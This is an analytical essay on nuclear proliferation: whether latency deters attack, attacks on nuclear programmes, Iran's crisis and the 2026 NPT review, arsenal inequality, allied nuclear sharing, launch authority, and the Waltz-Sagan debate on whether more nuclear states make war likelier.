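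Sanctions have a poor record against governments that have already decided to build a bomb. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment plant in April 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and by 1981 the United States wanted Pakistan's help enough to resume the aid. But that record leaves out any government that never started a weapons program because of the threat of sanctions.

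### Does being able to build a bomb make a country safer?

Many countries stopped at latency, and some may have found that it gave them part of what they wanted from a bomb. A latent country has no bomb to retaliate with, so any deterrent effect must come from what it might do later. Fuhrmann and Tkach suggest that it might finish a bomb before a long conflict ended, or that being attacked might persuade it to build an arsenal afterwards, leaving the attacker with a nuclear-armed enemy.

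Fuhrmann developed the idea in his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*. His *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) gives three conditions for success. The country must be able to make fissile material, it must convince others that it isn't set on building a weapon, and the stakes must be high enough to make a threat to build one believable. He considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan the best placed. The second and third conditions are in tension, since the country has to look content without a bomb yet ready to build one if provoked.

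Fuhrmann and Tkach used data on pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 to test whether countries with an enrichment or reprocessing plant were less likely to be targets of military disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as attacks. Having such a plant was associated with a nearly 40 per cent lower chance of being targeted, and the result held when they controlled for whether the target was actively pursuing a bomb. They describe the evidence as far from definitive and do not claim to have shown that the plants caused the difference. Countries with these plants also tend to have money, competent armies and powerful allies, which are hard to adjust for fully.

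Latency can also help a state bargain with an ally. In December 1964, two months after China's first test, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told the American ambassador that Japan ought to have nuclear weapons if others did. The following month President Lyndon Johnson assured him that the United States would protect Japan. *Atomic Ambiguity* argues more generally that doubt about latent states' intentions may give the United States a reason to cooperate with some of them. Japan had no reprocessing plant in 1964, however, so Sato was relying on what its industry could do in the future. The United States also had other reasons to protect Japan.

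Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark have argued that nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb, brings burdens as well as benefits, including a risk of sanctions. The burden is heaviest for countries whose rivals attack before a bomb can be built.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites or material in states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and about 2010. Most took place during wars that had already begun, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway in the Second World War and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Israel's attacks in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were not part of a wider war.

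The Iraqi target was Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and the IAEA inspected. Iranian aircraft damaged it slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. Israel destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The head of the IAEA saw the raid as an attack on the inspection system, because Iraq had accepted the inspections meant to show the reactor was harmless. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. Iraq then put its effort into secret enrichment, which neither inspectors nor Israeli pilots could find.

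Other governments came close to attacking. American officials under Kennedy discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs or small nuclear weapons against China's programme. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if the strike had gone ahead. The small number of deaths at Osirak therefore understates the danger of such attacks.

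A country's nuclear sites were more likely to be attacked if it was authoritarian or had a history of violent conflict with the attacker. Every country without nuclear weapons whose sites were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also sought the bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear sites, perhaps because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other.

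*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) tested several explanations against all the cases it could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered doing so. Fear of what the other state would do with a bomb made an attack more likely, but the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to prevent one. The second finding does not fit well with the individual histories, since American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and India spared Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that the study counted plans as well as attacks, and fear of the consequences may keep a government from carrying out a strike without keeping it from planning one.

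These findings are compatible with the 40 per cent fall in military disputes. Latency may protect the average country that has it while exposing a few to attack, depending on who their rivals are and what those rivals believe. Japan has far more separated plutonium than a large arsenal would need, but it also has an American security guarantee and inspectors who vouch for it, both of which Iran lacked.

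### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, so the visit never happened, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites.

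The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be working. They also left the IAEA unable to say how much uranium enriched close to weapons grade Iran has, or where it is. Before the bombing, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that stock, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency and Western governments believed in early 2026 that most of it was intact, ThePrint reported, and much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan that seem to have escaped destruction.

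Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September it agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo, then cancelled them in November after the agency's board passed another resolution against it. American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes damaged buildings at the Natanz enrichment site and a heavy water plant, and destroyed or damaged a structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr.

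Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and in June Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions. The two sides left the future of enrichment to a final deal, to be reached within 60 days. But fighting resumed in late June, about two weeks after Pakistan announced the agreement.

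The dispute over Iran's nuclear program was still unsettled in the autumn. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, inspectors visited only Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The agency still did not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran's security chief insisted that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Trump suggested in early November that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). By December he was casting doubt on the talks (Arms Control Association, 2026, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*).

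Iran is strong evidence against the idea that latency deters attack by itself. It met the first of Fuhrmann's conditions but not the second, because its enemies did not believe that it meant to stop short of a bomb. It is less clear whether latency helped Iran bargain. The promise to lift all sanctions was a large concession, and the uranium was one reason for it, but Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the world's oil trade. The attackers set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium but lost track of the uranium it had already enriched. That may have been a good trade if Iran was about to build a bomb, but if it was still undecided, the strikes gave it a reason to build one and made it easier to do so in secret.

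### The treaty's 2026 review

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years. The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, during the ceasefire, and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft had dropped a passage condemning the attacks on Iran's inspected sites.

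Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five recognised nuclear powers as well as Iran, saying the five refused to discuss disarmament seriously. The five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deleted text, including references to the urgency of disarmament and to halting production of fissile material.

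The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, and the treaty had survived two earlier failures. The dispute over Iran is more serious than the lack of a document because it concerns what a country gets in return for letting inspectors in. Iran's critics say that it broke the rules and lost the protection that comes with keeping them. Iran answers that two nuclear-armed states, one of which has never joined the treaty, bombed sites that were under inspection. A government that could build a bomb, and is now deciding whether to keep holding back and accepting inspections, could reasonably conclude either that it should cooperate more fully than Iran did or that it should let inspectors see less.

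## Did the spread of nuclear technology even out power?

In 1945 only one government could decide to use a nuclear weapon, and now nine can. Their arsenals are very unequal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated how many warheads each country had available for use in January 2026:

| Country | First test | Usable warheads | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 45.2% |
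| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 38.0% |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 6.4% |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 3.0% |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 | 2.3% |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 1.9% |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 1.7% |
| Israel | none declared | 90 | 0.9% |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 0.6% |

The United States and Russia hold 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads. China's arsenal is growing fastest, but even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the US or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). All these figures are estimates, and they became less certain in February 2026 with the expiry of New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their arsenals.

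The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) own 95 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. The same five have permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council, but not because they have the bomb. The UN Charter assigned those seats in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The government in Taiwan kept China's seat until 1971, seven years after Beijing's first nuclear test. India has nuclear weapons and has wanted a permanent seat for decades, but it still does not have one.

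### What a small arsenal buys

The table exaggerates the inequality in one respect. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a secure second strike, meaning enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to hit back. North Korea's 60 warheads may not give it a secure second strike, but an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all.

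North Korea is poor and heavily sanctioned. Yet in June 2018 Kim Jong Un became the first North Korean leader to meet a sitting American president, less than a year after testing missiles that could reach the United States. The meetings did not end the sanctions. Iran stopped short of building a bomb, and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026. Comparing the two countries probably overstates how much the bomb protects North Korea, because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul long before the country had nuclear weapons.

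Pakistan's nuclear arsenal has given it something to offer a much richer country. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia, and its defence minister suggested that its nuclear capabilities "will be made available" to the Saudis. According to Kristensen and Korda, he also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". In May that year, the arsenal had not stopped India from striking Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles.

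Israel's weapons freed it from some American pressure. Historians believe that in 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel would not test a bomb or announce that it had one. The weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973.

All three countries became harder to coerce, but none gained much ability to make others obey. Their weapons also widened some gaps in power. An Israeli or North Korean bomb narrows the gap with the United States but widens the gap with neighbours that have no nuclear weapons.

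Civil technology has not given any country comparable leverage, though a few states may gain bargaining power from being close to a bomb. Ukraine had 15 power reactors, which produced about half its electricity, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The reactors did not deter the attack, and within days Russian troops had seized the largest plant, at Zaporizhzhia. Germany and Japan are far more powerful than North Korea in most ways, but their power comes from wealth and industry.

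### Suppliers and their customers

Civil nuclear sharing gave power to suppliers as well as recipients, and suppliers seem to have intended this. They favoured allies and other useful partners, and *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided their choices.

A reactor can run for 60 years, during which it needs spare parts, specialist maintenance and fuel assemblies made for its design. The original seller is usually the easiest source of all three. The seller has a larger role at Akkuyu in Turkey, where Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, finances, builds, owns and will operate the power station under a 2010 agreement. Turkey gets electricity from a plant that Rosatom controls.

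Losing a nuclear fuel supplier takes longer to cause harm than losing a gas pipeline, because reactors usually refuel only every year or two and their owners can store spare fuel. Owners can also change suppliers, though not quickly. Ukraine loaded its first American-made test assemblies into a Russian-designed reactor in 2005, but didn't stop buying Russian fuel until 2022.

Rich countries can also come to depend on foreign suppliers. The United States dominated the supply of enriched uranium in the 1950s and 1960s, but in 2023 it bought about a quarter of the enriched uranium for its power stations from Russia. Congress banned these imports in 2024 but allowed waivers until 2028, because American companies could not replace them immediately. Russia then announced export restrictions. Four companies, Urenco and one each from Russia, China and France, do nearly all the world's commercial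 enrichment. A customer can sometimes get better terms by making them compete, which would have been impossible with the single Authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially in India, have long called its rules "nuclear apartheid". Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons for the second time. He objected that five countries insisted their own weapons kept them safe while telling everyone else to do without them, and asked why deterrence should work for the West and not for India.

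Defenders of the treaty reply that limiting the number of nuclear arsenals required unequal rules. The five nuclear powers were not going to disarm in the 1960s, so the realistic alternative was a world in which any country could build a bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons also had reasons to prevent that. A country that renounces the bomb falls behind the five, but it may avoid an arms race with its neighbours, who are often more likely to attack it. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, began the campaign for a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in 1958.

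That is a good argument for the bargain made in 1968, but a weaker one for keeping it forever. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. A growing majority of countries reject nuclear weapons as a threat to collective security, but the countries that have the weapons can ignore that majority.

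Suppliers have also relaxed their rules for a country strong enough to resist them. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that refuse full inspection. India could then buy reactors and fuel abroad while keeping its weapons and several uninspected reactors. Members of the treaty had to give up nuclear weapons to get the same access.

### Allies with access but no control

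Under NATO nuclear sharing, allies train to deliver American nuclear bombs, but only the American president can authorize their use. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 of these bombs at six or seven European bases.

American control of the nuclear weapons it kept in Europe was once looser than the rules implied. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with a congressional committee and saw German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, guarded by one young American sentry with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm them without a code from the American chain of command.

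The United States also considered giving its allies a larger role through the Multilateral Force, which it promoted in the early 1960s. The force would have had 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris nuclear missiles, with crews drawn from several NATO countries. American officials hoped it would satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb of its own. But the allies would have paid for ships and crews without being able to launch a missile unless the United States agreed. West Germany was interested, France refused and Britain was unenthusiastic. President Johnson stopped pushing the plan in December 1964.

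The Soviet Union had strongly opposed any arrangement that brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons, so the end of the Multilateral Force made it easier to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States argued that stationing bombs in Europe under American custody did not break the treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons. Critics object that the allies train in peacetime to use these weapons even though they have promised never to receive them.

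Allies do gain a voice in planning from these arrangements, and a bomb on their soil ties the United States more closely to their defence. Doubts about the United States under President Trump have increased European interest in nuclear sharing. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and rejoin the NATO mission, which would give its air force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. Britain has its own nuclear missiles on submarines, but the bombs for these aircraft would be American.

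France has offered its neighbours even less control. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", under which nuclear-capable French jets can deploy temporarily to allied bases. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) emphasises that the weapons and the command chain stay French. Only French pilots would carry the weapons, whereas Belgian pilots may carry American bombs. Macron also ruled out jointly defining the vital interests that might lead France to use its weapons, according to Barone's *More warheads, less transparency* (2026).

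Ten countries had joined the initiative by October, including Britain, Germany and Poland. Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026) quotes a minister from one of them, who expected France to allow about as large a role in its deterrence as the United States does in its own. In October, British fighters escorted French jets on a simulated nuclear strike, the first joint exercise of its kind. In November, Sweden, which had given up its own plans for a bomb in the 1960s, held its first exercise with France under the initiative. The Netherlands and Denmark signed agreements with France on 2 and 3 December. The Brussels Times' *Denmark and France announce nuclear deterrence pact* (2026) reports that Denmark expects joint training and better access to intelligence.

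The French scheme gives European governments a second protector in case the first leaves, which improves their bargaining position with both, but it does not make any of them a nuclear power. Chatham House suggests that this is partly intended, because Poland's prime minister has talked about acquiring nuclear weapons and a role in French deterrence might make that less attractive. Giving allies a role in deterrence without control of the weapons can therefore limit the number of independent arsenals by keeping those allies dependent.

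### Who gives the order inside a country

Even if every country had the same number of warheads, most people would have no more say in whether they were used. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and no law requires the consent of Congress or the defence secretary. Macron has said that the final decision in France rests solely with the president. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system.

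The American literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. Leaders used to need money from a legislature and the cooperation of many soldiers to fight a large war, so others could obstruct them. A nuclear war needs only a few people and can be over before a legislature meets. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the secret wartime bomb project became a model for presidents who wanted to act without telling Congress. If Scarry is right, the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states has given nine small groups the power to start a nuclear war and left the citizens of those states no better able to check them.

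The argument is strong when applied to the decision to start a nuclear war, but weaker when applied to executive power in general. American presidents fought in Korea and Vietnam without declarations of war and without using nuclear weapons. Large standing armies, intelligence agencies and economic crises have also strengthened executives. Nuclear weapons are also of little use against a leader's own citizens.

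Presidential control also began partly as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority. Eisenhower loosened that control in the late 1950s by authorising some commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, such as an attack that cut them off from Washington. This increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war without giving any of them a new way to stop one.

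Requiring several people to agree would check a leader's power much better than letting each of them act alone. In 2016 two members of Congress proposed a version of this, a bill to bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but it did not pass. Such rules might make deterrence less believable by slowing decisions, though this objection is much stronger for retaliation than for a first strike.

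### What the American monopoly bought

The American nuclear monopoly had its greatest effect in August 1945, when the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs and Japan had none with which to retaliate. Japan surrendered within days, although historians disagree about how much the bombs mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. After that, the United States gained few concessions from the Soviet Union through its monopoly, as the Berlin blockade suggests.

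The nuclear monopoly may have given the United States more influence over its allies, who wanted its protection but also resented depending on it. At a meeting in October 1946, British ministers were inclined to reject a bomb programme as too expensive. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had recently been lectured by his American counterpart. He told them that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and Britain went on to build one.

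Many later conflicts have set a country with nuclear weapons against one without them, which gives a partial test of how much power a monopoly gives. China fought American troops in Korea from 1950, 14 years before its first nuclear test. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. In these cases the weaker side apparently judged, correctly, that its opponent would not use a nuclear weapon over limited stakes. But none of these conflicts involved a true monopoly, because other nuclear powers existed and might have reacted.

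Statistical studies disagree about how much nuclear weapons help a country get its way. In 2013 Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats that states had made to extract concessions, and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others. Another 2013 study, by Matthew Kroenig, found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win a crisis between two nuclear powers. The studies cover different situations, and there have been too few nuclear crises to settle the question. But neither suggests that a nuclear advantage is enough to make other countries comply.

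A nuclear monopoly is therefore less useful for ruling other countries than it seems, because being able to destroy a city is not enough to govern it. A monopoly is still dangerous. The American monopoly was brief, the United States had few bombs, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that influential people in the government seriously considered giving the monopoly up. A government with more bombs, a longer lead and fewer scruples might have demanded much more, or attacked any country that tried to catch up.

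## Do more nuclear-armed states make nuclear war more or less likely?

The spread of nuclear weapons gave nine governments the power to start a nuclear war, but it may also have given all of them more reason to avoid one. Scholars have argued for more than forty years about which effect is larger.

### Why more nuclear states might be more careful

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or rapid spread. His first premise is that rulers want to survive and consider what they stand to lose, even if they are cruel or reckless in other ways. Before a conventional war, leaders can't be sure who will win, and they can expect limited suffering if they lose, so an optimistic leader may take the gamble. Nuclear weapons make that gamble much less attractive, because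 even an attacker who is unsure whether it would lose two cities or ten knows that attacking is a bad idea.

He also assumed that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. Warheads are easy to hide and move, so a poor country could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies believe it had more. An attacker would need to find and destroy every real weapon. In 1962 American air commanders promised they could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

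Waltz saw no reason to think new nuclear states would be less responsible than the old ones. He noted that Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, stopped provoking Britain as soon as it seemed British troops might come. Military rulers did not worry Waltz much either, because generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows how a nuclear war would go. He wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that governments would have time to learn to live with them.

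As part of this argument, Waltz expected the United States and the Soviet Union to keep dominating world politics and making it predictable, but the Soviet Union collapsed ten years later. He also set a lower standard than preventing catastrophe, writing that if weak states used nuclear weapons, "the world will not end". A small nuclear war probably wouldn't end the world, but it could still kill millions of people.

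### Why armed forces might not be careful enough

Scott Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, which began as a 1994 article, starts with the people who handle nuclear weapons. Armed forces follow routines, protect their budgets and concentrate on their own part of a problem, so they may do things that no sensible government would choose. Sagan lists three requirements for stable deterrence: nobody attacks a rival while its arsenal is new and small, each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody fires a weapon by accident or without permission. He looks for failures mainly in the United States, where they should be hard to find because it had a professional military under firm civilian control.

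On the first requirement, American officers kept recommending preventive war for years after the Soviet Union got the bomb. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the air force, urged his colleagues to prepare for decisions that might lead to general war before the Soviet arsenal grew large enough to destroy the United States. Eisenhower rejected such ideas, asking officers what they would do with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan fears that nobody will overrule the generals in countries such as Pakistan, where the army has often governed. Still, no state has launched a preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival. The attacks on nuclear programmes described earlier targeted countries that did not yet have the bomb.

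States have a mixed record of protecting their nuclear weapons from a first strike. The US Navy's leaders did not want submarine-launched missiles, which became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, and civilians had to push for them. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about its missile submarines through an undersea cable and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine found the cable and tapped it. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure way to retaliate until the early 1980s. These cases suggest that hiding weapons is harder than Waltz thought. But nobody attacked China during those years, which supports his view that an attacker's doubts are often enough to deter it.

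The third requirement is the one that states have come closest to failing. Sagan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. Several American near misses fit that description:

- **Malmstrom, October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at an air force base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without outside approval. Someone later altered the evidence to keep senior commanders from finding out.
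- **Tampa, 28 October 1962.** The North American air defence command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Only when nothing exploded did staff discover that a radar operator had loaded a test tape.
- **Thule, 1960s.** The air force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar in Greenland, to check whether a lost signal meant a Soviet attack. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs, so a crash that set one off would have looked like the attack it was there to detect. One of these bombers did crash near the base in January 1968. It scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion.

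Newer nuclear states have accidents too. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. Some newer nuclear states may also build cruder weapons. Inspectors who examined Iraq's unfinished bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought a stray rifle bullet might have set off a bomb built to it.

None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, which could reflect either safety margins or luck. The American ones are also better evidence about large arsenals on high alert than about the number of nuclear states. Sagan would like the United States and Russia to copy some newer nuclear states, which have kept small arsenals with the parts of their weapons stored separately. But unassembled weapons are easier to destroy in a surprise attack. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter recognised in 1958 that dispersing weapons and keeping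 them on alert helps to deter an attack but makes an accident more likely, as Narang and Sagan recount in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). The choice is hardest for a state with few weapons and a hostile neighbour.

### Perhaps the bomb changed little

John Mueller, another American political scientist, doubts that the bomb has had much effect. Fuhrmann quotes him as saying that its spread has had "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible, consequences". Mueller has argued since the 1980s that the memory of the Second World War and the victors' satisfaction with what they had would have kept the great powers from fighting each other even without nuclear weapons.

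If Mueller is right, Waltz credits nuclear weapons with a peace that had other causes. Mueller also thinks people exaggerate the dangers of proliferation, but that doesn't follow from the first point, because a bomb that does nothing to keep the peace can still go off by accident.

### The statistical dispute

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in smaller disputes. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. If two rivals are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer starting a small conventional one. When only one state had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely.

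Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated an earlier analysis which had implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. They found that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. After changing the methods and adjusting for earlier conflict between the same states, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war. They also found no significant difference in small disputes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more small disputes, but not more wars.

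As in the studies of civil sharing, there are too few cases to rule out an effect. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, give figures for 1954 to 2010. A pair-year is one pair of states in one year, and the conflict scores run from 0 to 7:

| Nuclear states in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
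| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs of nuclear states appear to be about 25 times as prone to conflict as pairs with no nuclear weapons, but most of the non-nuclear pairs are ones like Tanzania and Turkey, which would have little to fight about in any case. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, while India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the group's total conflict score in 2 per cent of its pair-years. The results for nuclear pairs therefore depend heavily on how a researcher treats that one rivalry.

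Bailo and Goldsmith tried to make a fairer comparison by studying three nuclear rivalries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined data from other pairs of states to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons on both sides. Only one of the three rivalries fitted the prediction that conventional conflict would increase.

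Other studies suggest that nuclear weapons discourage attacks on their owners. Suh (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's evidence in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* and found that nuclear states were less likely to be targets in military disputes, while the evidence that they start more disputes was fragile. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, although crises were about as common. Some of the conflict may take another form, as Atwell and Logan (2026) found in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that two nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly.

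On balance, these studies give Waltz some support, since attackers seem to be more careful around nuclear states. But they measure conventional conflict and crises, because no war has ever involved both sides using nuclear weapons. Nuclear war could become more likely even as wars become rarer, if each remaining crisis is more likely to go nuclear.

### India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani troops had crossed the line that divides Kashmir between the two countries and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India drove them back in fighting that killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war. Nuclear weapons on both sides did not prevent the war, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line even though it had the stronger army.

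The political scientist Robert Powell proposed an explanation in 2015. In his model, using more force improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the chance of nuclear war, so the stronger side holds back. The weaker side can then start a small fight that it would otherwise expect to lose. If this happened at Kargil, fear of nuclear war helped cause the conflict as well as limit it.

The motives are hard to establish, however, and Bailo and Goldsmith set out two incompatible accounts of India's restraint. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said that political leaders wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly thinks that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason, but he infers this without a clear public statement from Indian leaders. Gerchicoff's *Restraining Kargil* (2013) also favours the nuclear explanation. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear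 Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes the theory's other claim, that the bomb encouraged Pakistan to attack.

India later became less restrained. In 2019 it bombed undisputed Pakistani territory, which Narang and Sagan say was the first time one nuclear power had bombed another's undisputed territory from the air. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in the part of Kashmir that India controls. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan that it described as militant bases, and the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

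Neither side used a nuclear weapon, and both stopped quickly, as Waltz would have expected. But he also expected nuclear states to become more cautious over time, and India attacked more sensitive targets in 2025 than in 1999 or 2019. Strikes near nuclear forces are especially dangerous because Pakistan might mistake them for an attempt to destroy its arsenal and feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. Three crises are too few to establish a trend, but they give little support to the idea that rivals become safer with experience.

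### How the risk grows with the number of states

Simple arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose each nuclear state has a 0.1 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in any year, whatever the others do. Each state then has a 0.999 chance of not using one that year. The 0.1 per cent is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real figure.

- Five states over 50 years make 250 state-years. The chance that none of them uses a weapon is 0.999 multiplied by itself 250 times, or about 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of nuclear use.
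- Nine states make 450 state-years. The chance of no use falls to about 64 per cent, which leaves a 36 per cent chance of nuclear use.

The totals depend heavily on the yearly figure:

| Yearly risk per state | Five states over 50 years | Nine states over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 36% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% |

Nine states are no more dangerous than five only if the risk per state falls to five-ninths of its earlier level, a drop of about 44 per cent. In the middle row, that is a fall from 0.1 to about 0.056 per cent a year. The required percentage drop is almost the same in the other rows, so we can estimate it without knowing the true risk.

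Waltz would reject the assumption that a state's risk does not depend on who can retaliate. By this arithmetic the world is safest with one nuclear state, yet the only nuclear attacks in history came when only one state had the bomb. Sagan would object to treating all states as equal, because those with weak civilian control or crude weapons may be more dangerous than average. The risks are also not independent. One state's alert can frighten another into firing, which makes the danger greater than the sum. But a nuclear war between two states is a single event, and the calculation may count its probability twice.

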